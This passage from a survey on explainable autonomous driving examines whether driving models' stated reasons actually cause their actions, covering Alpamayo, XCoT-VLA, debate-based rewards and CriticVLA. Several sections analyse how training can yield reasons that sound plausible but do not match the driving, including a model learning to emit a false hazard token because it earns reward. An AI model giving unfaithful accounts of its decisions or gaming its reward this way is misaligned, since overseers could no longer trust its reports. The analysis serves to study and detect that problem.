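Attention can show that another car matters without showing how. In *Grounded Relational Inference*, Tang, Srishankar and colleagues (2021) begin with the example of one car merging in front of another, where each matters to the other but one is cutting in and the other is yielding. They also object that the 2018 justifier's text need not match how the controller works. In their model, the relation between two cars is part of the computation that produces the driving.

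They build on Neural Relational Inference, an earlier method in which an encoder sorts the relations between moving objects into a few types, and a decoder reproduces the objects' paths from those types. The types are whatever helps the decoder, so they have no names. Tang and colleagues name them in advance as "follow", "yield", "cut in" and "no interaction", and define each by a reward. The total reward of car j is

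r(j) = r_own(j) + Σᵢ r_k(i, j)

where k is the type of relation that car i has to car j. The first term rewards smooth driving at a suitable speed. The reward for "no interaction" is always zero.

In the simulated scenes, "follow" includes the term

−w (gap − desired gap)², with w = 1 + e^ψ

Training can adjust ψ, but w always stays above 1, so training cannot remove the term. With w = 2 and a desired gap of 8 metres, the penalty is 2 × 4² = 32 if the car meant to lead is 12 metres ahead. If that car is 5 metres behind, the gap counts as zero and the penalty is 2 × 8² = 128. The follower can then raise its reward by slowing down until the other car has passed.

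Tang and colleagues compared this model with the version without named relations, using simulated traffic and recordings from two US highways. They measured each model's root mean square error in position along the road.

| Scenes | Relations matched, named types | Relations matched, unnamed types | Error, named types | Error, unnamed types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated following | 100% | 66.7% | 0.24 m | 0.05 m |
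| Simulated lane change | 99.95% | 55.9% | 0.53 m | 0.11 m |
| Recorded following | 100% | 64.1% | 1.70 m | 1.44 m |
| Recorded lane change | 98.6% | 29.0% | 7.12 m | 6.53 m |

The constraint made the relations match much better but the paths match somewhat worse. For the simulated traffic, Tang and colleagues knew the true relations because they had programmed them. For the recordings, they used their own hypotheses about how the drivers were interacting, so the 98.6% figure measures agreement with a human interpretation. They acknowledge that the unnamed types might be another sensible way to describe the same traffic.

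Their most informative experiment tested whether a model given the relation "follow" would still follow in unfamiliar situations. They fixed the relation and started the follower closer to the leader than in any training example, or even ahead of it. In the simulated scenes, the model with named relations succeeded every time. In the lane-change case, it waited for the leader to pass before moving into its lane. A third model, trained on the correct relation labels but without the rewards, had reproduced the familiar simulated paths more accurately than either of the others, with an error of 0.04 metres for following. But it failed more often as the starting positions became less like those in training. It had learned which paths went with the label "follow" in the training data, which was not enough to make it follow reliably from new positions.

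The rewards constrain the model strongly but make it hard to extend. Tang and colleagues had to design a reward for each relation by hand, training was unstable, and the scenes contained only a few cars, whose relations never changed. The model receives the cars' positions and speeds instead of camera images. Its encoder also infers the relations from a complete recorded path, while a car on the road would have only past data.

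*Interpretable End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Li and Tomizuka, 2020) placed a weaker requirement on a policy that does use a camera, together with a laser scanner. Its network compresses the sensor history into a latent state, a short list of numbers from which the policy chooses its action. A decoder must be able to turn the same numbers into a semantic mask, a small bird's-eye picture of the road, the planned route, the surrounding vehicles and the car itself. The simulator supplies the correct mask during training, while on the road the decoder would draw it from the latent state alone.

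Over 10,000 simulated frames, the decoded masks differed from the correct ones by 0.032 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Chen and colleagues regard this as high accuracy, but the average is a poor measure of whether the decoder reproduces individual cars. A mask has 64 × 64 = 4,096 pixels, so completely leaving out a car that covers 18 of them raises the error for that frame by at most 18 / 4,096, or about 0.004.

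Individual masks are more useful. In one collision at a junction, the other car was missing from the mask. In another, the mask showed the other car inside its own lane, though that car was partly blocking the policy's lane. These masks suggest that the latent state was wrong before the policy chose an action. They do not show what the policy does with a correct latent state, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives no intuition about how the policy makes its decisions. The latent state must contain what the mask shows, but it can also contain other things that the policy may rely on. For example, the mask has no traffic lights, so it could not reveal whether the policy had learned to slow down at a red light because other cars stop there.

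### Shared features and causes

In *Driving Behavior Explanation with Multi-level Fusion* (2020), Ben-Younes, Zablocki and colleagues wanted to explain a policy without restricting it. As in the red-light example, different causes can lead to the same action, so their explainer combines the path with features from the middle of the driving network. It never receives the camera image directly. On a dataset of 104 hours of driving around San Francisco, it identified the labelled cause with a mean average precision of 50.96, where 100 is perfect. A simpler explainer attached to the network's last layer scored 48.39. The driving error was 1.33 with or without the explainer.

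These figures rest on Ben-Younes and colleagues' stated assumption that if a network learns to imitate a human driver, the driver's reasons are also the network's reasons. The network that brakes for a dashboard lamp, from the thought experiment on causal confusion, is a counterexample. Driving and explaining are also not fully separate. Ben-Younes and colleagues trained the two together, so errors in the explanations could alter the driving network's features. The network predicted paths equally well, as the unchanged error shows, but it may have used different features to do so.

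The same issue arises wherever one network learns both actions and reasons. If h stands for the shared features, then

action = f(h), reason = g(h)

The reason is not an input to f, so overwriting it would leave the action unchanged. Suppose h contains three numbers, for the red light, the car ahead and the junction. The action could depend only on the junction and the reason only on the light. If all three always appear together in the training scenes, both outputs will be correct and the joint loss will be low. The network will then have learned from joint training to represent and name the red light, but not to stop for it.

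One of Xu and colleagues' experiments suggests that actions and reasons can draw on different features. Their network has one branch for individual objects and one for the whole scene. Without the object branch, the score for actions fell from 0.734 to 0.704, while the score for reasons barely changed, from 0.422 to 0.419. Details about objects therefore helped the network predict actions more than reasons, even though most of the reasons are about objects. This evidence is indirect because the experiment compares separately trained networks and does not trace the decision inside any one of them.

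Later work on language-based driving models supports the distinction. *GraphPilot* (2025) trained such a model with scene graphs, which list the objects in a scene and the relations between them. Even when the model drove without the graphs, simple classifiers could recover the relations from its internal state more accurately than from that of a model trained without graphs. Supervision with human concepts therefore shapes the features, but the policy does not necessarily use the information that a classifier can recover. In *Grounding What Shapes the Plan*, Cho, Zhou and colleagues (2026) make the related point that correctly grounded reasoning does not by itself ensure good driving. Their model, GroundAct, adds an explicit path from the things the reasoning refers to to the planned actions.

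The early designs differ in whether they use the stated reason to compute the action. Xu and colleagues' list of reasons, Chen and colleagues' mask and Ben-Younes and colleagues' explanation are not used this way. The advisable model does use the sentence, but it also receives the image and the speed reading, so it can bypass the sentence. In Grounded Relational Inference, the relation selects which part of the network processes each pair of cars, so changing "no interaction" to "yield" changes the computation. Tang and colleagues suggest that a safety driver could correct the relation when the model misinterprets a scene. Concept layers and the consistency training of 2026 are later attempts to connect reason and action more closely.

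### Checking a short list

A short list of reasons still has an advantage over free text, because people can check each item, such as whether there is a red light in the scene. Xu and colleagues' network scored only 0.422 on its reasons overall, and 0.208 when each of the 21 counted equally, which makes its weakness plain. Scores for free text can hide such weakness. Ben-Younes and colleagues found that always answering "because the light is red" earns a CIDEr-D score of 59.50 on BDD-X, only about 2.5 points below the 2018 rationalization model. A list also keeps counterfactual tests manageable, because an experimenter can add or remove the object named in each of the 21 reasons in turn and observe whether the action changes.

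Xu and colleagues argue that a list of reasons also helps after an accident. They write that if the car drove through a junction with a red light and pedestrians, it must have failed to detect one or the other. This holds only if detecting them would have made the car stop. A network whose actions and reasons only share features could correctly list both the red light and the pedestrians and still drive through.

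The main drawback of the list is that it leaves out causes nobody thought of. Xu and colleagues give the example of a broken tree limb in the road and propose adding such cases as they come up. *GRAVA* (2026) uses a more flexible rule, under which every interaction or decision in the model's reasoning must be traceable to at least one object found in the scene. Both approaches can cover the tree limb. Learned shortcuts, such as "the car is already standing still" or "there is usually braking at junctions", are harder to cover. These two are not among the 21 reasons, and people labelling a scene would have little reason to suggest them.

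A list of reasons can sometimes expose a shortcut that isn't on the list. Suppose the junction policy from the red-light example also accurately predicts which of the 21 reasons apply. At an empty junction with a green light, it would stop but predict none of the six listed reasons for stopping, and a simple program could flag the mismatch. At a red light, it would stop and correctly report that the light is red, so the program would flag nothing.

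## Language models that drive and explain, 2023 to 2026

The 2018 design needed two networks, a controller and a text generator, plus an alignment penalty to connect them. A language model that accepts images can output numbers as well as sentences, so researchers began to train one model to drive and explain. The policy itself largely replaced the separate justifier.

### One model, three answers

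*RAG-Driver* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes specialist systems, which have separate branches for explanations and controls, from generalist systems, which produce both from the same backbone. ADAPT is a specialist, while DriveGPT4 (2023) and RAG-Driver itself are generalists.

RAG-Driver receives eight video frames and the car's recent speed, curvature, acceleration and course, written out as numbers. It then answers three questions in order: what the car is doing, why, and what its speed and course will be in the next frame. In one example, the car has been travelling at about 10 m/s and has begun to brake. The model's description is that the car moves forward and then stops, its explanation is that traffic has stopped in front, and its predicted speed for the next frame is 2.42.

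The prompt also includes two similar driving scenes from BDD-X, with the annotators' descriptions and explanations. A small network retrieves the scenes by comparing video and motion. Yuan and colleagues trained it to treat two clips as similar if annotators had described and explained them in similar words, so the retrieved explanations tend to suit the current scene.

| Retrieved examples | CIDEr for reasons | Speed error (m/s) | Course error (degrees) |
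|---|---|---|---|
| none | 58.9 | 0.67 | 5.61 |
| chosen by video alone | 83.1 | 0.78 | 5.61 |
| chosen by the trained network | 109.1 | 0.69 | 4.48 |

Yuan and colleagues' results only partly support their claim that aligning text with control signals in these examples makes the explanations faithful and introspective. Choosing examples by video alone brought the reasons much closer to the annotators' wording, but it made the speed predictions worse and left the course predictions unchanged. Examples chosen by the trained network reduced the course error, so they helped with more than phrasing. But most of the improvement in the reasons came without better speed predictions, which are the relevant ones when a car brakes.

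Merging the modules did not by itself produce better reasons. DriveGPT4 scored 102.7 on BDD-X, and the two-branch ADAPT scored 102.6. RAG-Driver scored only 17.1 for its reasons on 58 question-and-answer pairs from London, up from 4.7 without retrieved examples.

### Writing first, acting second

RAG-Driver produces its reason before the next control signal, and later driving VLAs have kept that order. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, describe it as two steps, in which the model generates a reason from the scene and then a path from the reason and the scene. Together the steps give

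p(reason, action | scene) = p(reason | scene) × p(action | reason, scene)

The scene includes the camera images, the car's past motion and any instructions. It appears in both factors, so the action can still depend on it directly. The equation is the product rule of probability, so it holds for every model that outputs a reason and an action, including one that ignores its own text, for which p(action | reason, scene) = p(action | scene).

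Suppose two models approach a red light. Each writes "the light is red" 98% of the time and "the light is green" 2% of the time. Model A stops with probability 0.99 after writing "red" and 0.05 after writing "green". Model B stops with probability 0.99 whatever it has written. Both write "red" and then stop with probability 0.98 × 0.99 ≈ 0.97, so their records look almost the same. They behave differently only when the text is wrong, and then model B is safer. If a policy acts on its stated reasons, mistakes in those reasons also affect its driving, which may be one reason training doesn't reliably produce such a policy.

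### From the text to the path

How easily a driving model can ignore its written reasoning depends partly on how that reasoning connects to the planned path. AutoVLA, a 2025 model built on the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL, generates its reasoning and then its movements in one sequence, using tokens from a fixed codebook of physical movements. The reasoning is part of the context in which the model chooses each movement, but so are the images. AutoVLA can also choose to skip the reasoning and output movements directly, so it must be able to plan without it.

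The chipmaker NVIDIA divides the work in its Alpamayo models, which *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) introduced. A language backbone, Cosmos-Reason, writes a short "chain of causation", such as "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side". A smaller network called the action expert then generates the path by flow matching, a technique closely related to diffusion. It starts with random controls a and repeats the update

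a ← a + 0.1 × v(a, scene, reason)

ten times, where v is the correction the network has learned to make. For training, NVIDIA's researchers mix recorded controls with random noise and teach the network to output the recorded value minus the noise. If the recorded acceleration is −2 and the noise is 0.5, the target is −2.5, and ten steps of 0.1 × (−2.5) lead from 0.5 to −2. The result is 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature, covering a little over six seconds.

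The action expert receives the backbone's stored internal state for the images, the past motion and the reasoning together. Nothing forces it to use the reasoning.

In *ORION* (2025), the language model condenses what it has processed into a planning token, and a generative planner uses that token to produce the path. ORION's text is a series of questions and answers about the scene. Manalu and colleagues point out that the planner receives the numbers that represent the token, not the text. The text can therefore affect the path only by changing the token. This channel is narrower than Alpamayo's, but its numbers are unlabeled and can carry information about the scene that the text never mentions.

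### How NVIDIA trained Alpamayo

Cosmos-Reason had already learned from 3.7 million questions and answers about the physical world. NVIDIA's researchers then trained the driving model in three stages.

In the first stage, the backbone learned to output a path as 128 tokens, two for each of the 64 steps, and the action expert learned to generate the same path as continuous controls. The researchers kept the expert's errors from changing the backbone. The token version of the path helps with training, especially the later reinforcement learning, but on the road the car follows the expert's version. So any agreement between text and path that the backbone learns with its own tokens has to carry over to the expert, which is a separate network.

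The second stage was supervised fine-tuning on a dataset of 700,000 video segments with written reasons. It minimizes −log p(reason, action | scene), which splits into

−log p(reason | scene) − log p(action | reason, scene)

Model B from the red-light example could score well on both terms. The researchers acknowledge that this training does not force the text and the path to agree. In one of their examples, the text describes the car stopping at a stop sign and then accelerating, while the planned path stops halfway and never resumes.

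Training with reasons improved the paths. On challenging scenes, a model with 0.5 billion parameters that output only a path had an error of 0.994 metres, measured as the average displacement error (ADE) of the best of six sampled paths. Adding the names of basic manoeuvres, such as "gentle decelerate", reduced the error to 0.928 metres, and writing full reasons instead reduced it to 0.868. Naming what the car does, without any cause, therefore gave about half of the gain. The other half may come from the causes, but as with Xu and colleagues' list of 21 reasons, the extra labels could also have improved the shared features without making the path depend on the text.

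The third stage was reinforcement learning. For each scene, the model generated a group of reason-and-path pairs, and each pair received a reward. A pair's advantage, A, is its reward minus the group's average. Training raised the probability of each pair with a weight proportional to exp(βA), while a penalty kept the model close to its second-stage version. With β at 1 and rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0, the weights are 0.53, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.07, so the model learns mostly from the best pair.

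The reward has three parts. A large reasoning model grades the written reason from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the label in the dataset. A consistency check converts the path into basic manoeuvres and extracts the intended behaviour from the text. It awards 1 if the two match in both speed and steering, and 0 if they don't or if the program cannot interpret the text. The last part penalizes distance from the recorded path, collisions and jerky motion.

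NVIDIA's researchers tested combinations of these rewards on the 0.5-billion-parameter model.

| Training | ADE | Grade for reasons | Agreement of text and path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| + reward for reasons | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| + rewards for reasons and agreement | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| + rewards for reasons, agreement and safety | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

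The second row is the most instructive for anyone who relies on the written reasons. Rewarding the model for good reasons raised the grader's scores, but the reasons matched the driving less often. The grader compares the reasons with labels that observers wrote, so its scores measure something close to plausibility.

The reward for agreement fixed this, but it checks only the manoeuvre. "Stop because the light is red" and "stop because the car ahead has stopped" both earn 1 if the path stops. The grader only compares causes with the label, and no part of the reward depends on whether the named cause affected the path. Agreement can also increase either because the path comes to follow the text or because the text comes to predict a path the model would have chosen anyway.

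### Which released models received reinforcement learning

These gains belong to the small research model, and NVIDIA's published models differ in how much of the procedure they received.

| Model | Release | Parameters | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1, originally Alpamayo-R1 | December 2025 | 10 billion | no |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | March 2026 | 10 billion | yes |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | August 2026 | 34 billion | yes |

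Alpamayo 1 originally had the same name as the paper that describes the reinforcement learning, so it is easy to assume that the released model was trained this way. In the notes to the code for *Alpamayo 1*, NVIDIA says that the released 10-billion-parameter model did not go through that stage. The next version did, according to NVIDIA's model card for *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026), and NVIDIA also reports reinforcement learning for Alpamayo 2 Super. But in a general overview, *LLM Info* (2026), NVIDIA lists reinforcement learning as the third stage of training without noting that Alpamayo 1 is an exception.

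The model card for Alpamayo 1.5 repeats the paper's improvements of 45% in the quality of reasons and 37% in agreement. The card still has a reminder right after these figures to update the number once the 10-billion-parameter model has one, so the 37% can't be taken as a measurement of Alpamayo 1.5.

Manalu and colleagues treat Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 as two versions of one architecture that differ only in this last stage, but the model cards show other differences. Alpamayo 1.5 uses a newer backbone, Cosmos-Reason2, and its card lists 3 million written reasons, against 700,000 on the card for NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1* (2025). Any of these changes could explain a difference in behaviour between the two.

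### Reasons written in hindsight

As with BDD-X, the reasons in these datasets come from observers, not the drivers. For Alpamayo, people labelled part of the data and vision-language models such as GPT-5 labelled the rest. Both used video from two seconds before a decision to six seconds after it. They had to take the causes from the first two seconds, so that no label relied on something that had not yet happened. The later six seconds and the car's recorded path showed which decision the driver made.

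This rule removes one hindsight error but leaves another. The labeller already knows that the car stopped and looks in the earlier video for something that would justify stopping. If the driver had another reason, such as a passenger's request, the labeller will still cite a red light or a stopped car.

NVIDIA's researchers also tell labellers to prefer the immediate cause. In their red-light example, if the car is not first in the queue, the label should name the stopped vehicle in front. The labels for *XCoT-VLA*, XPeng's model from August 2026, would probably name the light instead, so the same recorded stop can teach two models different reasons.

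XPeng bases its labels on recorded motion from three seconds before the moment in question to six seconds after it. Several vision-language models propose causes, and a program sorts these into categories to find the cause with the most agreement. A fixed rule then turns that cause and the motion into tokens.

Two of those tokens can describe the same movement. NAV_LEFT_LANE_CHANGE means changing left to follow the route, and EFFICIENCY_LEFT_LANE_CHANGE means changing left to make better progress. If the route requires the left lane and there is also a slow lorry ahead, three models might give the route as the reason and two the lorry, so the route would win the vote. But all five models received the same video and path, so their agreement can show which reason observers find most natural, but not which reason the driver had.

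XPeng's path generator may learn to use the text because the text draws on hindsight. During training, the generator receives the correct tokens rather than the model's own predictions. Those tokens come partly from the recorded future, so they can reveal something the images do not, such as that the driver is about to change lanes. Using them lowers the training error. XPeng reports that in lane-change scenes the sideways error at the end of the path fell from 1.616 to 0.648, as expected if the tokens helped the generator choose the right manoeuvre.

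The cause of a manoeuvre is less useful to the generator than the manoeuvre itself. If a lane change for the route and one for efficiency produce the same path, the generator does not need to distinguish their tokens. A model trained this way might therefore follow the manoeuvre in its text and ignore the stated cause. Even the written manoeuvre can have little effect on the path. Manalu and colleagues found that changing the decisions written by AutoVLA, ORION and the Alpamayo models moved their paths little compared with blanking their cameras.

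*XCoT-VLA* also includes an optional training stage that could cause the opposite problem, where the text controls the path but gives a false account of the scene. The model tries different token sequences and earns a reward for the resulting path, while the path generator stays frozen. The reward depends on the driving a token produces, whether or not the token is true. If HAZARD_YIELD happened to give smoother braking than DECELERATE, the model could learn to output it on an empty road.

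### An explainer that stays outside the driver

Some researchers still keep the driver and the explainer in separate modules. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (Braoui, Bouali and Farhi, 2026) combines a driver trained by reinforcement learning with a language model that explains its actions to passengers. A passenger asks for fast driving, a comfortable ride or a stop. If the car then seems to go against the request, such as by slowing down when the passenger wanted to go faster, the language model explains why.

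The driver is a Q-network, which estimates the future reward of each available action and picks the one with the highest. It can change the car's speed by −3 to +3 m/s in steps of 1 m/s. Its input is eight numbers: the passenger's command, the car's speed, the speed limit, the distance and relative speed of the car ahead, the distance and colour of the next traffic light, and the distance to the nearest pedestrian crossing the street. The car had no collisions in 25 simulated test runs for each driving style.

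The explainer, GPT-4.1-mini, receives the request, the chosen action and a written summary of the surroundings that omits objects more than 50 metres away. It does not receive the network's estimates. It is instructed to give the most safety-relevant nearby reason in a friendly and reassuring tone. The explainer is again the function g(scene, action), with the request included in the scene. Because its prompt calls for a safety reason, it will tend to give one even when the policy slowed for another reason.

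The factor the explainer selects may not be the one that caused the policy's action. Suppose a car is close ahead and a red light is 40 metres away. The reward for fast driving favours a following gap of about one to two seconds, so the policy might slow down to restore the gap. The explainer could reasonably judge the red light more important for safety and cite it instead. The passenger would hear a true statement about the road and a sensible reason for slowing, but the policy might have slowed even if the light had been green.

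This worry is practical because of how Braoui and colleagues trained the driver. At first they penalized it for failing to brake near red lights, but it either stopped too early or learned to run them. They then placed an invisible, zero-length vehicle at the stop line whenever the light turned yellow or red or a pedestrian appeared, so the car could brake as it would for any stopped vehicle. "I'm slowing because of the traffic light" is still a fair answer for a passenger, since the light made the invisible vehicle appear. But an engineer would need to know that the policy may be responding mainly to the distance reading and only slightly to the light's colour.

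One of Braoui and colleagues' sample explanations also seems to be wrong about the scene. The passenger was told that the car was accelerating to merge smoothly with traffic ahead. But the simulated road has one lane in each direction and the car cannot change lanes, so there seems to be no traffic it could have merged with. Braoui and colleagues present this as an example of a helpful explanation. They evaluated the explanations only qualitatively, citing a lack of standard measures for explanations given to passengers in real time.

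A counterfactual test would be unusually easy because the network has eight named inputs. An engineer could change the light from red to green, leave the invisible vehicle and the other inputs as they were, and check whether the network still braked. The engineer could then remove the vehicle while keeping the light red, and finally change both, in case either one alone is enough to cause braking. Running the small network these few extra times at each decision would give the explainer the information it now lacks.

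## Modules that judge driving decisions, 2018 to 2026

The Q-network in Braoui and colleagues' simulated car is a value function that scores each available action by its predicted return. If it gives 41 to slowing down by 1 m/s and 38 to keeping the same speed, the car slows down. The difference of 3 could come from a lower risk of collision or from a better following gap, because the reward adds these together before the network learns from it.

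A judger compares an action with a standard that people can inspect, such as a traffic rule or an expert's choice. Its verdict can change what the car does, whereas a justifier only adds a sentence explaining the action. Engineers can use the verdict to block an action, revise it before the car carries it out, or reward it during training. Some judgers also give a reason for the verdict, such as the rule that the action would break.

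### Commonsense checks

Gilpin argued in *Reasonableness Monitors* (2018) that machines that take over human decisions should be able to "defend the reasonableness of their actions". Her doctoral thesis, *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations* (Gilpin, 2020), describes two such monitors, one that checks descriptions of a scene and one that checks planned driving actions. Both examine only the output of the system they monitor, because its inner workings may be unreadable or a trade secret.

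Suppose a vision system outputs "a mailbox crosses the street". The monitor separates the actor, the verb and the object, then looks up the verb in ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts. "Cross" leads to the basic act MOVE, which requires an actor that can move by itself. ConceptNet lists a mailbox as an object, so the monitor judges the description unreasonable and gives this reason as its justification. If the description adds "in a hurricane", the act becomes PROPEL, because a storm can push a mailbox, and the monitor judges the description reasonable.

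Gilpin used a script to extract 221 candidate rules for driving actions from the Massachusetts driver's manual and kept 90. When a pedestrian is in the road at a green light, the monitor rejects a planner's proposal to drive on and gives the pedestrian as the reason. It approves a proposal to wait, with the explanation that a green light also means yielding to a pedestrian in the road.

The action monitor gave the correct verdict in all 24 test cases, which combined four traffic light states, three motions and the presence or absence of a pedestrian. These cases leave out speed and distance. One of the monitor's explanations is that a yellow light means "stop if safe", so going is unreasonable. But a car travelling at 14 m/s and braking at 7 m/s² needs 14² / (2 × 7) = 14 metres to stop. If the car is 5 metres from the line when the light turns yellow, vetoing "go" would make it stop in the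 junction.

The scene monitor misjudged 18 of 100 descriptions, 14 of them because of errors in ConceptNet. It accepted "a hamburger crossing the street" because ConceptNet listed a hamburger as food and food as an animal. Gilpin also points out that a reasonable caption may not match the image.

One hundred people rated 40 of the monitors' explanations for how convincing they were, which measures plausibility, and the average rating was 3.94 out of 5. Gilpin left for later work a monitor that would also examine a system's internal representations and explain what caused the system's decision.

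Similar rules can correct what a car perceives. *Commonsense Reasoning-Aided Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2025) checks the output of a vision model against rules, for example that vehicles in a lane with a red light should be stopped. The gain in accuracy depended strongly on how many frames the rules applied to. *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning* (2026) argues for such rules on the grounds that accidents are rare, so a learned system may have little training data on the situations that lead to them.

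In the red-light example, a correction rule of this kind could change the reading from green to red because the neighbouring cars had stopped. "The light is red" would then be an inference from those cars. But the rule would leave a record of the inference, unlike a policy that had learned to brake whenever other cars stop.

### Debate as a reward

Sukovic and Radanovic (2024), in *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making*, used a judge's verdicts to train a policy. Their experiment was on sepsis treatment, not driving, but it shows how a judge can shape a policy toward decisions that can be justified.

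The policy chooses doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Each dose has five levels, so there are 25 possible treatments. The policy's input is 44 facts about the patient, such as heart rate and age. Sukovic and Radanovic used the records of 18,585 patients and first trained a baseline policy only on patient outcomes.

They then trained a second policy, the justifiable policy, with an added reward from a debate. One agent argues for this policy's treatment and another argues for the baseline's. An argument consists of revealing one of the 44 facts, and the agents take turns until each has revealed three. A judge network receives only these six facts and gives each treatment a score. The debate's outcome is +1 if the justifiable policy's treatment scores higher, 0 if the scores are equal and −1 if it scores lower. Multiplying the outcome by 5 gives the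 debate reward r_d, and the policy learns to maximize the expected value of

R = Σₜ γᵗ [ (1 − λ) r_e(sₜ, aₜ) + λ r_d(sₜ, aₜ, bₜ) ]

where sₜ is the patient's state, aₜ the policy's treatment and bₜ the baseline's. The ordinary reward r_e is 15 if the patient survives and −15 if the patient dies, with smaller amounts along the way for changes in organ failure and blood lactate. λ sets the weight of the debate. Suppose that λ is 0.25 and the patient gets slightly worse, so that r_e is −0.5. If the policy's treatment wins the debate, the combined reward for that step is 0.75 × (−0.5) + 0.25 × 5 = 0.875. If it loses, the reward is −1.625.

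The judge learned from pairs of treatments, one of which was marked as preferred. If J(a) is its score for treatment a, the probability that a is preferred to b is

p = exp J(a) / ( exp J(a) + exp J(b) )

Scores of 1.5 and 0.5, for example, give a probability of 0.73. Sukovic and Radanovic assumed that a human judge would always prefer the clinician's actual treatment over a randomly chosen alternative, rather than collecting these preferences from people.

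They tested how often the judge picked the clinician's treatment when it received different kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Six facts chosen at random | 65% |
| Six facts ranked highest by SHAP, a standard measure of feature importance | about 70% |
| Six facts chosen by an agent arguing for the clinician's treatment | nearly 90% |
| Three from an agent trained without an opponent, three from an opponent | 38% |
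| Three from an agent trained in debate, three from an opponent | about 85% |

The figure of nearly 90% shows that the agents could persuade the judge when they argued for the right answer. The last two rows are a harder test, because an opponent argues for the other treatment. In that test, the agent trained without an opponent lost more often than it won. Debate training therefore produced evidence much harder to refute.

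The judge strongly favoured the justifiable policy's treatments over the baseline's, partly because the policy had trained on the judge's verdicts. The two policies chose the same treatment, and so received equal scores, about 49% of the time with λ at 0.25 but 35% with λ at 1, so the debate reward changed many decisions. Sukovic and Radanovic report that performance hardly suffered, although there was a trade-off that depended on λ. They estimated performance from past records, since neither policy treated any patients.

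They also trained policies with a judge that received all 44 facts. These policies agreed with the clinicians about as often as those trained with debate, in which the judge received only six selected facts, but they performed better as λ increased.

Sukovic and Radanovic want the evidence to include "the key information based on which an action was taken". But the debating agents receive only the patient's state and the treatment, and nothing from inside the policy, so their evidence is another function g(scene, action). The policy might raise a dose because of the patient's heart rate, while an agent wins the debate by citing blood lactate. The reward encourages the policy to choose treatments that an agent can defend, but doesn't require it to base those choices on the facts the agent cites.

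### A driving model that criticizes its own plan

*Judge, Then Drive* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents CriticVLA, a model that uses a judger to revise a plan before the car follows it. CriticVLA receives a front camera image, the car's speed and a navigation target, and first proposes a path without writing any text. The same vision-language model then receives that path along with the scene, writes a critique and outputs a correction.

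The critique marks six risks as true or false: collision, speed, direction, pedestrian, stop sign and traffic light. It then recommends a change, such as "reduce speed from 7.4 m/s to 3.5 m/s". Yang and colleagues built a dataset of 12.9 million flawed or rough paths to train the critic. About 2 million came from the model's first stage, and the team made the other 10.9 million by distorting an expert's paths, for example by steering the car into an obstacle.

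A program wrote the critiques for this dataset by comparing each path with the expert's. It marks a speed risk if the speeds differ by more than 0.5 m/s and by more than 20%. For example, if the planned speed is 7.4 m/s and the expert drove at 3.5 m/s, the program marks a speed risk and recommends slowing to 3.5 m/s. It marks a traffic light risk if there is a red light. The recommendation is based on what the expert did, but the marks don't establish why the expert did it. Because the program determines the two marks separately, a critique can list a red light and recommend braking even if the expert braked for a pedestrian.

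Yang and colleagues tested CriticVLA on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator, where the car's actions affect what happens next. SimLingo was the strongest earlier camera-only model in their comparison.

| Model | Driving score | Routes completed successfully |
|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 85.07 | 67.27% |
| CriticVLA, first stage only | 87.48 | 70.6% |
| Revision without a written critique | 87.49 | 71.06% |
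| Revision with a written critique | 87.97 | 72.27% |
| The same, with distorted expert paths added to training | 88.02 | 73.33% |

CriticVLA's success rate is about 6 percentage points above SimLingo's, but its first stage accounts for more than half of that lead. The critic adds 2.7 points, or six routes out of 220. The second and third versions of CriticVLA in the table had the same training data and differed only in the written critique, which added 1.2 points, or fewer than three routes. The figures are averages over three runs, so the written critique's benefit may be real, but it is small. It could also come from the extra labels alone, as with Xu and colleagues' list of reasons. A more direct test would be to change "collision risk: False" to "True" and check whether the path changes.

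The gains were larger in some situations. SimLingo succeeded on 57% of the overtaking routes and CriticVLA on 76%. In scenes where the car must join fast traffic, adding the critic raised the success rate from 20% to 100%, though there are only five such routes. Performance fell in construction zones. Yang and colleagues think advice to steer "left" is too coarse for small movements around cones. Performance also fell during successive lane changes, where the critic may change its recommendation from one frame to the next.

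Yang and colleagues also derived a lower bound on the quality of the revised path:

Q(A₁) ≥ β Q* + (1 − β) Q(A₀) − ρ L_Q (1 − β + L_C)

A₀ is the first path, A₁ the revised path and Q* the best quality possible in the scene. The critic closes at least a share β of the gap to Q* for paths in its training data, and ρ is the distance from A₀ to the nearest of those paths. L_Q and L_C limit how sharply the quality and the revision can change when the path changes slightly. Yang and colleagues estimate β at about 0.1. If Q* is 1, Q(A₀) is 0.7 and A₀ is in the training data, the revised path's quality is at least 0.1 + 0.63 = 0.73. For an unfamiliar path, the last term lowers the bound, possibly below 0.7. The bound explains why Yang and colleagues wanted many different bad paths in the dataset. It does not prove that the critic works, because it assumes that the critic improves the paths it trained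 on.

Further rounds of criticism helped little after the first revision. On a harder set of 44 routes, the model succeeded on 27 without revision, 32 after one revision, 33 after two and 31 after three. Yang and colleagues recommend a single revision.

### When judge and driver are the same model

Using one model for both roles saves computation, and Yang and colleagues could train the critic on the driver's own mistakes. But the critic may miss the same things as the driver. Both stages of CriticVLA use the same image encoder, which stays frozen while the critic trains. If the encoder fails to represent a pedestrian, the first path may lead toward them, and the critique may then mark no pedestrian risk.

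Suppose a driver misses 5% of hazards. If a judge also misses 5%, independently of the driver, both miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of hazards. If the judge misses the same hazards as the driver, both miss 5%. CriticVLA probably falls between these two cases, because additional training can teach the critic to use features that the driver does not use. Yang and colleagues' experiments do not include a separate critic, so they do not show how much independence would help.

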